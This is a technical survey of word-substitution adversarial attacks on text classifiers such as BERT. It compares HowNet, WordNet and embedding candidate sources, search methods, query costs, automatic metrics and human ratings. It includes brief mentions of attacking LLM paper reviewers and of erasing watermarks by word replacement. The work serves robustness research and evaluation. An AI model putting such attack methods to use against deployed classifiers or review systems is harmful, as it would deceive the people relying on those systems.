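| Ranking by placeholder | 92.3% | 344 | 55.3% | 232 |
| PWWS ranking | 95.1% | 1,300 | 58.2% | 395 |
| Greedy | 93.2% | 3,668 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Genetic | 89.3% | 11,015 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 95.6% | 19,810 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

With HowNet, a simple ranking needed 344 queries to succeed on 92.3% of reviews. The particle swarm used about 180 times as many queries and raised the success rate by only four points. With WordNet, a similar increase in queries raised it by almost 20 points. Extra searching therefore helped much more with WordNet's short lists than with HowNet's long ones, at least on long texts. With either source, plain greedy search did better than the genetic algorithm and used fewer queries.

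Greedy search also did nearly as well as beam search in almost every case. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, meaning that a replacement adds less damage the more replacements the text already contains. Greedy search tends to find near-optimal solutions to problems with that property.

On short texts, long lists of replacements can even reduce the number of queries. Against BERT on SNLI, the particle swarm search needed 398 queries with HowNet, 975 with WordNet and 1,248 with embeddings. Its first round contains 60 changed texts, and when the source offers many replacements, one of these texts will often fool the victim model.

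Running time was a serious obstacle for long texts. When Zhan and colleagues attacked TextCNN on 500 Yelp reviews with HowNet candidates, the particle swarm took more than four and a half days (402,452 seconds) on a single graphics card, while greedy search took under eight hours. With GloVe candidates, the swarm had finished only 168 of the 500 reviews after a week. This helps explain why researchers often test population searches on small samples or short texts.

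Zhan and colleagues found one reason why word rankings that take little computation miss successful attacks. When they deleted the least important word from a text and ranked the others again, an average of 72% of the words in Yelp reviews and 46% of those in MR sentences changed rank. Most shifts were between words of similar importance. Their search, PARSE, therefore treats a run of words with unstable ranks as a group and looks for the most damaging combination of replacements within it, while it handles stable words one at a time. With HowNet candidates against TextCNN on Yelp, the widest version of PARSE succeeded 96.8% of the time with 1,065 queries, compared with 96.4% and 3,327 queries for greedy search.

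Maheshwary and colleagues saved queries in two other ways. They identified important words without querying the victim, using the attention weights of a separate model trained on a different dataset. These weights indicate how strongly each word influences that model. They also avoided testing candidates that produce nearly the same text, by grouping similar texts and submitting only one from each group to the victim. To form the groups, a sentence encoder turns each changed text into a vector, and the method compares this vector with five random directions. Each comparison yields a 1 if the vector points broadly the same way as the direction and a 0 otherwise, and texts with the same five digits go into one group.

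Five binary digits allow at most 2⁵ = 32 groups, so ranking a word takes at most 32 queries, regardless of how many candidates it has. For "pie", which has 63 HowNet candidates, this would cut the number of queries from 63 to at most 32. Similar texts usually share a group, which reduces the number further. Against BERT on IMDB with HowNet candidates, the method used an average of 737 queries, compared with 81,351 for the particle swarm, and its success rate was 97.4% instead of 99.0%. The attack uses the full list only when it replaces a word, and most attacks replace few words.

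### Attacks that mix sources

The sources mostly suggest different words, so an attacker can pool them. Yang and colleagues combine WordNet synonyms with HowNet words that share at least one sememe with the original. Their HowNet rule is looser than that of Zang and colleagues, which for "ironsmith" allows only words with exactly the same four sememes. The looser rule allows any noun whose entry contains "human" or "metal".

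Pooling sources never removes a text from the search space unless the attacker also tightens the constraints. A complete search over the pool would therefore succeed at least as often as a search over the better source alone, even if the added words were poor. The attack by Yang and colleagues also replaces two-word phrases, so its overall success rate does not measure how much the HowNet words contributed. Isolating their contribution would require comparing the pool with an equally long list from a single source.

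An attack that combines two kinds of replacement can do worse than either kind alone. TextBugger combines misspellings with embedding neighbours, while DeepWordBug uses only misspellings. In Zhan and colleagues' greedy attacks on an LSTM with MR sentences, TextBugger succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for DeepWordBug and 88.9% for GloVe neighbours alone. Each attack had its own limits on what it could change, and these evidently mattered more than the variety of the candidates.

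Liu and colleagues mix sources more sparingly, using BERT's predictions only for words that have no counter-fitted vector. An attack could similarly use WordNet by default and HowNet only for words such as "pie" that have no WordNet synonyms. It could then replace words that it couldn't with WordNet alone, without adding co-hyponyms to lists that already contain a good synonym.

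## Automatic measures of meaning, grammar and fluency

Asking people to judge thousands of altered texts is slow and expensive, so most papers on word substitution also report automatic scores. *LBA* (2026), an attack that needs only the victim model's final answer, uses the same four kinds of score as the 2020 studies: the share of words changed, the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, the perplexity of the new text and the increase in grammatical errors. HowNet does well on some of these scores, but the scores miss many changes of meaning, and some favour sources with long candidate lists.

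### What each score measures

The modification rate is the share of words changed. It does not depend on what the new words mean, so replacing "pie" with "tart" counts the same as replacing it with "popcorn".

Sentence similarity depends on the angle θ between the vectors that an encoder gives the two texts. Some papers report the cosine of this angle. Others report the angular similarity, usually defined as

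1 − θ/π

An angular similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.95, so the two scales are easy to confuse. Chiang and Lee give TextFooler's minimum as a cosine of 0.878, which equals an angular similarity of 0.84. Maheshwary and colleagues give the figure as 0.84, so both papers may describe the same limit.

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. The model, often GPT-2, reads from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of N words, the perplexity is

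exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | earlier words))

A perplexity of 100 means that the model's average uncertainty about each word is equivalent to a choice among 100 equally likely words. Because the formula averages over the whole text, a bad replacement raises perplexity less in a longer text. If a new word is 100 times less likely than the old one and nothing else changes, perplexity rises by 31% in a 17-word sentence but by only 5% in a 100-word review.

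For grammar, researchers run a checker called LanguageTool on the texts before and after the attack and report the percentage increase in errors.

### Separating the source from the search

Zang and colleagues report these scores for three complete attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews:

| Attack | Modification rate | Increase in errors | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, genetic search | 7.41% | 4.22% | 106.12 |
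| WordNet, greedy search | 4.49% | 4.48% | 98.60 |
| HowNet, particle swarm | 3.69% | 1.57% | 90.74 |

The HowNet attack is best on all three measures. They attacked only texts of 10 to 100 words, so a rate of 3.69% means fewer than four changed words in a typical review. But each attack has its own search method, which also affects the scores. An appendix to the paper covers every combination of source and search. With greedy search for all three sources, the results against BERT are:

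| Dataset | Measure | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Modification rate | 5.53% | 4.49% | 3.97% |
| | Increase in errors | 4.45% | 4.48% | 1.79% |
| | Perplexity | 97.21 | 98.60 | 92.31 |
| SST-2 | Modification rate | 9.23% | 8.51% | 8.14% |
| | Increase in errors | 3.04% | 4.12% | 2.21% |
| | Perplexity | 276.42 | 316.30 | 279.35 |
| SNLI | Modification rate | 11.80% | 11.60% | 10.09% |
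| | Increase in errors | 13.73% | 11.65% | 7.81% |
| | Perplexity | 206.46 | 285.00 | 207.71 |

On IMDB, the complete embedding attack has a modification rate 3.72 points higher than the complete HowNet attack. Switching the embedding attack from genetic to greedy search removes 1.88 points, replacing embeddings with HowNet removes another 1.56, and switching from greedy search to particle swarm removes the last 0.28. By this calculation, about half of the gap comes from the genetic search. The word source matters more if the search stays genetic, because replacing embeddings with HowNet then lowers the rate by 3.14 points, from 7.41% to 4.27%.

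HowNet has the lowest modification rate with every search, dataset and victim model, but the gaps on short texts are tiny. On SST-2 with greedy search, the rate is 0.37 percentage points lower with HowNet than with WordNet, or one fewer changed word in every 16 sentences of 17 words. On SNLI, the attacks change roughly one word per hypothesis on average. Any attack must change at least one, so there is little room for the sources to differ on this measure.

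HowNet's perplexity advantage over embeddings mostly disappears when both use the same search method. With greedy search, across both victim models, HowNet has the lowest perplexity in three cases and embeddings have the lowest in the other three. One of HowNet's three results is doubtful because the paper prints the same value, 276.53, for two different searches. WordNet has the highest perplexity in all six cases.

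The attacks that use the two leading sources also include an extra step that affects these scores. The embedding attack's language-model filter should lower perplexity, and the HowNet attack's inflection step should reduce grammatical errors. The scores therefore reflect these steps as well as the source of the substitutes.

Another weakness of the perplexity figures is that they average only successful attacks, which cover different texts for each substitution source. Greedy search, for example, fooled BERT on many more IMDB texts with HowNet than with embeddings. Some of the five-point difference in perplexity may therefore come from the original texts, whose perplexity Zang and colleagues do not report.

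### How much similarity each change costs

Yoo and colleagues avoid the missing baseline by reporting how much perplexity rose from the original text. They also measured angular similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. For greedy search against BERT on the film-review sentences of MR, they found:

| Source | Words changed | Sentence similarity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 7.25% | 0.900 | 31.8% |
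| HowNet | 6.14% | 0.887 | 36.5% |
| WordNet | 10.26% | 0.864 | 102.8% |

WordNet substitution scores worst on all three measures. It doubles the texts' perplexity under GPT-2, partly because TextAttack's WordNet code does not inflect the replacement words.

The comparison between HowNet and embeddings is more informative. HowNet changes fewer words, yet its texts end up less similar to the originals, so each of its changes must cost more similarity. A rough way to estimate the cost is to subtract the similarity score from 1 and divide the result by the percentage of words changed. For greedy search against BERT, this gives:

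| Dataset | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| MR | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| SNLI | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.015 |

By this estimate, each HowNet replacement reduces similarity more than a WordNet or embedding replacement does on every dataset. On SNLI, HowNet changes the fewest words of the three sources and still produces the least similar texts (0.889, against 0.903 for WordNet and 0.915 for embeddings). Substituting co-hyponyms, such as "pear" for "apple", would produce this pattern. WordNet's individual changes appear to reduce similarity relatively little, and its low overall similarity on MR comes from the number of words it has to change. The estimate assumes that similarity falls in proportion to the number of changes, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

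The three sources were also not scored on the same texts. For each source, Yoo and colleagues kept only the texts that every search method had attacked successfully. Of the 500 MR sentences they used, the least successful search against BERT succeeded on 17.0% with embeddings, 48.8% with HowNet and 53.4% with WordNet, so the averages can cover at most 85, 244 and 267 sentences. The embedding attack had very few permitted replacements, so the sentences it succeeded on were probably the easiest to attack, and easy sentences need fewer and milder changes. Scoring only the sentences successfully attacked with all three sources would remove this bias.

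During the WordNet attacks, a constraint was supposed to reject any text with a similarity below 0.9, but the finished texts average 0.864. The constraint and the final score must therefore work differently. The constraint may have compared each text with the version before the latest change, as Chiang and Lee report for BAE. Several small drops in similarity could then add up to a large one.

### Why longer lists need fewer changes

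A low modification rate suggests careful editing, but an attacker can also get one by having more words to try. Suppose every candidate has a 2% chance of changing the victim model's answer by itself. In a sentence with eight replaceable words and three candidates for each, there are 24 possible single replacements, and the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%

With eleven candidates per word, there are 88 possible replacements, and the chance rises to 83%. The attacker with the longer lists can usually stop after one change, while the attacker with the shorter lists usually needs at least two. The words in the longer lists are no closer in meaning to the originals. Real replacements aren't independent of one another, but extra candidates have the same effect as long as some of them work.

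Yoo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they switched from greedy search to the particle swarm on MR, the share of words changed in attacks on BERT rose from 10.26% to 16.08% with WordNet, but only from 6.14% to 6.46% with HowNet. The swarm changes words partly at random, so it soon finds a change that works when the lists of substitutes are long, but probably accumulates many useless changes first when they are short.

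Long substitute lists also let an attack succeed on harder texts, which tend to need more changes and so raise the average modification rate. HowNet has the lowest rate despite this, so its advantage on texts that every source can break may be larger than the tables suggest. But the modification rate only counts changed words, and one bad replacement that reverses the correct label can alter the meaning more than three good synonyms.

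### Testing the measures on bad replacements

Chiang and Lee tested whether the usual measures can detect replacements that change the meaning. The cosine similarity of counter-fitted word vectors was only slightly better than chance at separating right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.627. The curve is drawn by varying the minimum similarity a word needs to be accepted. It plots precision (the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms) against recall (the share of right-sense synonyms that are accepted).

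Word similarity was much better at detecting random words, with an area under the curve of 0.900 for common words and 0.919 for rare ones. A minimum similarity can therefore remove unrelated words, but it would remove few wrong-sense replacements, the most common fault of WordNet attacks. It would probably also accept many of HowNet's co-hyponyms.

To test a measure of sentence similarity, Chiang and Lee took news reports that TextFooler had attacked and replaced between one and ten of the words it had changed. All the replacements in a given text came from one category, such as synonyms that fit the word's sense in context, antonyms or random words. They then used the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare a stretch of about 15 words around the latest change with the same stretch of the original.

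Even when words were replaced with random common words, the average cosine similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Attacks often set their minimum similarity around 0.85 or lower, and BERT-Attack's strictest setting is 0.7, which the average random replacement would pass. Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored about the same as synonyms for the right sense. Other forms of the original word scored highest, although they are often ungrammatical.

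The likely cause is that the two texts share most of their words, and few encoders learn to distinguish such pairs during training. Comparing whole texts instead of short stretches raised the scores further. An encoder trained on a billion pairs of texts gave similar results. A smaller model trained on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better, but was still poor at separating synonyms for a word's intended sense from synonyms for its other senses.

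BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using BERT's vectors, has a related problem, because unchanged words match themselves almost perfectly and keep the score high. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) used TextFooler and BERT-Attack against language models that review scientific papers. TextFooler changed 7.6% of the words in the altered sentences, and BERT-Attack changed 13.6%. The BERTScores were 0.989 and 0.983, which the paper treats as evidence that the meaning survived. But with 92.4% of the words unchanged, TextFooler's score could be about 0.92 even if the new words had nothing in common with the old ones.

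Yoo and colleagues required a BERTScore of at least 0.9 for HowNet substitutions, a constraint that is doubtful by the same arithmetic. Changing one word in an 18-word sentence leaves 17/18 of the words, or 94%, unchanged. Real scores are somewhat lower because a new word also shifts its neighbours' vectors, so the check rejects some texts. But a single replacement can easily change the meaning and still pass.

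Grammar checkers miss many errors too. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool found no mistakes and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per sentence. For example, it found nothing wrong with "IBM to hires even more new workers". If it missed a similar share of the errors in the WordNet attacks, the published figures could understate the gap in grammar between WordNet and HowNet.

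TextFooler-Adj uses LanguageTool as a constraint and rejects any text in which the tool finds new errors. Any new errors in the texts it accepts are therefore ones that LanguageTool misses, such as "Recall Voted". A score that an attack uses as a constraint can't also be an independent test of the finished texts.

Perplexity measures only how well a word fits its context. Changing "good" to "bad" may barely affect it, while a rare but accurate synonym can raise it sharply. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) treats fit and closeness of meaning as separate goals. To balance them, its method gives a language model the original sentence next to a copy with the word hidden.

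Low perplexity isn't always good, either. In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) studied watermarks, hidden signals that identify machine-written text. Three older watermarking methods cut perplexity to 30–42% of its normal level by making the text repetitive and so easier to predict.

### Language models as judges

Harel-Canada and Sahai also measured how much various edits damage a text, because an attacker might try to erase a watermark by replacing words. They used a reward model, a language model trained to score the quality of AI-written answers. The table shows the average change in its score for texts by two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model:

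| Edit | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Random WordNet synonyms | −3.3 | −3.8 |
| Deleting 30% of words | −3.3 | −4.3 |
| BERT's top prediction | −5.6 | −6.8 |
| Random words of similar length | −6.8 | −7.7 |

BERT's replacements lowered the reward model's score more than WordNet's did, even though WordNet's are often rare and awkward. Harel-Canada and Sahai explain that BERT's top prediction tends to be a common word that fits the immediate context but is vaguer than the original.

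The two edits changed different numbers of words. The WordNet edit gave each word a 30% chance of replacement but skipped words with no WordNet synonym. The BERT edit always changed 30% of the content words with at least four letters. Some of the extra damage must come from the extra changes, but it is impossible to tell how much from the published averages. Neither edit selected words to fool a classifier, so the results may not carry over to adversarial attacks, which select the most damaging candidates.

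The reward model also scores a text as an answer to a prompt rather than checking whether an edit preserved the original's meaning, so a fluent answer with different content could still score well. In the table, deleting 30% of the words lowers the reward score about as much as the WordNet edit does. Harel-Canada and Sahai warn that reward models fail to detect some faults, and in their own results one watermark made the text repetitive but hardly affected the reward score.

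Other researchers ask a language model to compare the two texts directly. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes software that makes small changes to prompts, and uses Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether each change preserves the meaning. Across 313 pairs of texts, changes meant to preserve meaning passed 67% of the time on average, compared with 15% for changes meant to alter the content. Word-level changes passed 74% of the time, but this group mixes synonyms with typos, missing words and split words, so the figure is weak evidence about synonyms alone.

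The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the cosine similarity of the texts' embeddings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Tran concludes that cosine similarity adds little to the judge. But with a correlation of 0.57 the two still disagree in many cases, and without human ratings there is no way to tell which was right. The judge also mistakenly accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is hard to read as the same question.

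*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) goes further and argues that neither BERTScore nor cosine similarity reflects the quality of altered texts well. One reason it gives is that BERT captures limited information about antonyms and category membership, which is a serious gap when a measure must distinguish words such as "pie" and "cheese". Its attack uses a language model to score similarity and sets a minimum score. This may work better than a sentence encoder, but the attack can still exploit the model's scoring errors, as TextFooler-Adj did with LanguageTool's errors.

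*LBA* uses GPT-4o to test automatically whether the altered texts keep their labels. GPT-4o labels each text, and the "consistency rate" is the share of its labels that match the correct ones. If the attack fools GPT-4o, a valid adversarial example is counted as one whose label changed.

Language models can also supply the candidates. In *Conceptizer* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B suggest single-word replacements for a marked word in a sentence, and gpt-oss-120B filters them. The instructions specify words with the same meaning in that sentence and the same grammatical form, which addresses the two most visible faults of WordNet attacks, wrong senses and missing inflection, before filtering. A similar model could score individual replacements from HowNet, WordNet and embeddings, which would separate the quality of the words from the number of candidates each source supplies.

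## Human judgements of meaning and label

To test whether altered texts kept their labels, Zang and colleagues drew 200 altered SST-2 sentences from each attack and had three online workers mark each one as positive or negative. An altered sentence counted as valid if the majority chose its original label. The workers also rated how natural each sentence looked, from 1 (machine-generated) through 2 (not sure) to 3 (human-written).

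| Texts | Label kept, BiLSTM | Label kept, BERT | Naturalness, BiLSTM | Naturalness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, genetic search | 65.5% | 74.5% | 2.21 | 2.17 |
| WordNet, greedy search | 72.0% | 66.5% | 2.19 | 2.17 |
| HowNet, particle swarm | 70.5% | 72.0% | 2.21 | 2.18 |

The workers matched the original label for 90.0% of the unaltered sentences, and significantly less often for the sentences from every attack. No two attacks differed significantly from each other. Embeddings came last against the BiLSTM and first against BERT, but chance can produce such a reversal in samples of this size. With 200 sentences per attack, the margin of error on the difference between two attacks is about nine percentage points. Reliably detecting a true difference of five points would take about 1,300 sentences per attack. The test therefore rules out a very large gap between the sources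 but can't show that they are equally good.

The percentages also look better than they are, because workers had only two possible answers and guessing would match the original label half the time. A figure of 70% is halfway between guessing and the 90% that workers scored on unaltered text.

The naturalness ratings are weak evidence about any of the attacks, because unaltered sentences averaged only 2.30, closer to "not sure" than to "human-written", and no attack scored significantly lower.

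### The loosened embedding attack

HowNet had higher success rates mainly because it supplied more candidates. Zang and colleagues gave the embedding attack a similar advantage by loosening all three of its limits on candidates, which let it keep up to ten words instead of four. On SST-2, its success rate rose from 67.7% to 90.3% against the BiLSTM and from 66.2% to 83.5% against BERT. But the share of altered sentences that kept their label fell to 59.5% and 56.5%, significantly below the 70.5% and 72.0% for HowNet. The published p-values match one-sided tests, but the differences remain significant if the p-values are doubled.

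This is the best evidence for the sememe method. The loosened attack's lists could be almost as long as HowNet's average, and it succeeded nearly as often against the BiLSTM. If HowNet's only advantage were the length of its lists, an embedding list of similar length should have preserved labels about as well. Multiplying each success rate by the share of labels kept gives a rough estimate of how many of the attacked sentences ended up both fooling the model and keeping their label:

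| Attack | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, original settings | 44% | 49% |
| Embeddings, loosened | 54% | 47% |
| WordNet | 53% | 43% |
| HowNet | 66% | 66% |

Against BERT, loosening the embedding attack produced more successes but slightly fewer valid ones.

The two attacks still differed in more than their source of substitute words. The HowNet attack used the particle swarm, while the embedding attack used the genetic algorithm, which tends to change more words. Against BERT with the original settings, the embedding attack changed 10.4% of the words in a sentence and the HowNet attack changed 8.2%. Zang and colleagues give no modification rate for the loosened version. Each additional change could alter the sentiment, so the search algorithm may account for part of the gap.

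The loosening also changed three settings at once, and another way of reaching ten candidates might have admitted fewer poor substitutes. WordNet had no loosened version, although an attacker could lengthen its lists by adding broader and narrower terms. A cleaner test would use the same search method for every source, limit the number of changed words and have people rate the same sentences.

### HowNet against TextFooler

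*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compares HowNet with a different embedding attack and with people. The researchers asked 43 online workers to alter 170 IMDB reviews one word at a time while preserving meaning and grammar. After each step, the workers saw how a RoBERTa classifier, a later relative of BERT, responded. The researchers then ran four attacks from TextAttack on the same reviews, and separate groups of people rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results on five-point scales.

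| Source of the changes | Fooled the model | Sentiment kept | Fall in naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet, particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 0.17 |
| Embeddings, TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 |
| Embeddings, genetic search | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 |
| BERT with the word hidden, BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 |

The last two columns cover only texts that fooled the model, and the naturalness column includes only those that also kept their sentiment. A negative number means raters found the altered reviews slightly more natural than the originals.

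HowNet and TextFooler are the fairest pair to compare because both fooled the model on practically every review, so their ratings cover nearly the same texts. TextFooler kept the sentiment 11 percentage points more often, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance with about 170 reviews each. Among the texts that kept their sentiment, TextFooler had changed more of the words (8.4%, compared with 5.4% for HowNet). Raters found HowNet's texts more natural, though that difference was only just significant.

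TextFooler accepts distant neighbours, as the loosened embedding attack does, yet it preserved sentiment better than HowNet. Unlike the genetic attack, it checks sentence similarity and, when several candidates would fool the model, chooses the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. HowNet's advantage in preserving labels may therefore hold only against embedding attacks that lack such checks.

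The people did worst, even though they weren't choosing from a list of bad candidates. They were trying to change the classifier's answer, and changing the sentiment is an easy way to do it. However, they needed far fewer queries, with an average of 10.9 for a successful text, compared with about 141,000 for the HowNet attack.

One negative review called a film "one of the dullest movies" its writer had ever seen. A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest", TextFooler changed it to "neatest" and the HowNet attack changed it to "deepest". The last two turn the phrase into praise, but raters still gave both versions the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of the text made the writer's opinion clear. A bad replacement is less likely to change the overall sentiment of a long review than of a 17-word sentence, which may be why the HowNet attack kept 82% of labels on IMDB but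 only about 70% on SST-2.

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, returned to the texts that had kept their sentiment and examined the substituted words. People typically chose replacements that were 1.8 times rarer in the classifier's training data than the original words. HowNet's replacements were about 11 times rarer and TextFooler's about 12 times. HowNet's were also further from the originals in counter-fitted vectors, with an average cosine distance of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for TextFooler and 0.47 for people. This measure favours TextFooler, which takes its candidates from vectors of this kind, but people's replacements were closer still even though people don't use such vectors.

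### A larger survey

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy collected 378 people's ratings of nine attacks. The texts were reviews of up to 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes, altered to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Participants first saw texts without the originals, gave each one a sentiment label and said whether they thought a computer had altered it.

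| Attack and source | Correct label | Judged to be altered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler, embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Faster genetic attack, embeddings | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS, WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack, masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm, HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE, masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE, masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |

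HowNet did far worse here than the embedding attacks, and participants suspected its texts more often than those of any other attack. The design implies about 210 ratings per attack, so the 22-point gap between HowNet and TextFooler is much too large to be due to chance. The 11-point gap between HowNet and WordNet is probably also real, but it would not meet the strict 0.01 significance level that Dyrmishi and colleagues use.

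The sampling explains some of HowNet's poor result. Dyrmishi and colleagues grouped the altered texts by modification rate, in bands of five percentage points up to 40%, and aimed to show people equal numbers from each band. HowNet attacks usually change few words, so the sample had a much larger share of heavily altered texts than the attack normally produces. Because this removes HowNet's advantage of needing few changes, the survey is a better test of the replacement words, though it represents typical attacks poorly.

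The genetic attack never changes more than 20% of the words, so its raters saw less heavily altered texts. TextFooler has no such limit, and its texts still kept their labels far more often than HowNet's. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the modification rate and label preservation, so the sampling should matter less for labels than for naturalness.

Unlike the test by Zang and colleagues, both this survey and the study by Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues also used TextAttack, whose version of the HowNet attack omits the original 25% limit on changed words. Their results apply to the attack that most researchers now run, but may not fairly represent the original method.

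### Meaning is harder to preserve than the label

Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves both the meaning of a text and the class that people assign to it. The ratings above largely support the claim about sentiment labels. Morris and colleagues tested the claim about meaning on two embedding attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, but not on attacks that use WordNet or HowNet.

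Earlier researchers often asked people how similar two texts were. Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two long texts similar just because they share most of their words. The team instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one of TextFooler's texts, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

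They then used human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler. The resulting attack, TextFooler-Adj, requires a cosine of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences. Its average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, depending on the dataset. People also found the changes harder to spot. When they had to sort real from altered film reviews, their accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The cost was most of the attack's success against BERT:

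| Dataset | TextFooler | TextFooler-Adj |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing it raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the limit on sentence similarity raised it to 28.7%.

These figures matter for interpreting HowNet's lead in the experiment by Yoo and colleagues, who applied the word-similarity threshold of 0.9, which people had helped to set, only to the embedding attack. If people had rated both sets of texts, they might have judged the less successful embedding attack to be more faithful to the originals.

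*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* applies an even stricter standard to TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, but does not cover HowNet. People rated 100 replacements from each attack in context, where a score of 5 out of 7 meant "somewhat agree". The average rating was above 5 for 24% of the replacements from TextFooler, 13% from PWWS, 7% from BERT-Attack and 3% from BAE.

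Most attacks replace several words, and the paper counts an altered text as valid only if every replacement is. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words, the estimated share of valid attacks is

Σ p(i) × qⁱ

If each replacement has a 24% chance of being valid (q = 0.24), a text with three replacements has only a 1.4% chance. The paper concludes that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

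That estimate treats the replacements in a text as independent. If good replacements tend to occur together, more texts would pass, though probably still a minority. The paper argues that the estimate is instead too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even when each one is acceptable alone.

An estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's texts preserve meaning can be consistent with a finding that 86% or 93% keep their sentiment. The relevant figure depends on the task. A sentiment classifier only has to identify the opinion, but a system that answers questions about the text has to get the details right.

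Dyrmishi and colleagues also had people compare HowNet texts with their originals and rate how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). HowNet averaged 1.99, WordNet 2.09 and TextFooler 2.47. HowNet and WordNet barely differ, and both are near 2, which stood for "somehow", so neither knowledge base preserved meaning well despite its hand-made entries.

### Inference

Almost all of these ratings concern sentiment. Zang and colleagues used human raters only for SST-2, and Morris and colleagues used the inference datasets only for work that needed no human raters. Yet HowNet had a large lead over WordNet on inference, where swapping co-hyponyms such as "pie" and "cheese" is most likely to change the correct answer.

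Replacing a word with a co-hyponym can turn entailment into contradiction, but a hypothesis that already contradicts the premise will usually still contradict it. If co-hyponyms account for much of the success of HowNet-based attacks on SNLI, that success should therefore be concentrated in pairs that were originally entailments. Researchers could check this from existing attack results without recruiting raters.

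In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people check adversarial examples for inference tasks, including examples made with HowNet. They built their benchmark, AdvGLUE, by attacking five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Three are inference tasks: MNLI, RTE (which has only two labels, entailment or not) and QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). The other two are SST-2 and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing).

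Automatic filters first removed any altered text that failed to fool all three victim models, which were based on BERT and RoBERTa, or that had more than 15% of its words changed. Five trained workers then labelled each remaining text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four gave it its original label.

The final test set contained 496 texts from the HowNet attack, 286 of them in the inference tasks. It also contained 431 from TextFooler and 324 from BERT-Attack. On MNLI, only 4.4% of the HowNet attack's successful texts were kept, compared with 9.3% on SST-2.

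According to the paper's abstract, about 90% of adversarial examples change the meaning or mislead people, but automatic filters rejected most of these before any person saw them. On MNLI, the filters removed 81% of the HowNet texts. The next table, calculated from the published filter rates, therefore covers only the workers' verdicts. It shows the share of texts that passed among those that reached the workers. For texts on which at least four workers agreed, it also shows how often they chose a label other than the original.

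| Task | HowNet: passed | TextFooler: passed | BERT-Attack: passed | HowNet: new label | TextFooler: new label | BERT-Attack: new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 35% | 37% | 48% | 42% | 37% | 27% |
| MNLI | 23% | 22% | 20% | 50% | 46% | 60% |
| RTE | 32% | 43% | 32% | 52% | 36% | 52% |
| QNLI | 28% | 25% | 24% | 39% | 37% | 49% |
| QQP | 29% | 29% | 17% | 54% | 52% | 73% |

When workers agreed on the label of a HowNet text from MNLI, it differed from the original label half the time. In those cases, a model that changed its answer may have been right. This supports the worry about inference, but TextFooler's figure is nearly as high and BERT-Attack's is higher. The agreed label differed from the original more often for HowNet than for TextFooler on all five tasks, though the gap is large only on RTE. The RTE figures are the least certain because that dataset supplied only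 277 original pairs.

People passed almost the same share of texts from the two attacks, but more of TextFooler's texts had already failed the limit on changed words. HowNet's larger contribution from MNLI therefore doesn't come from a higher human approval rate.

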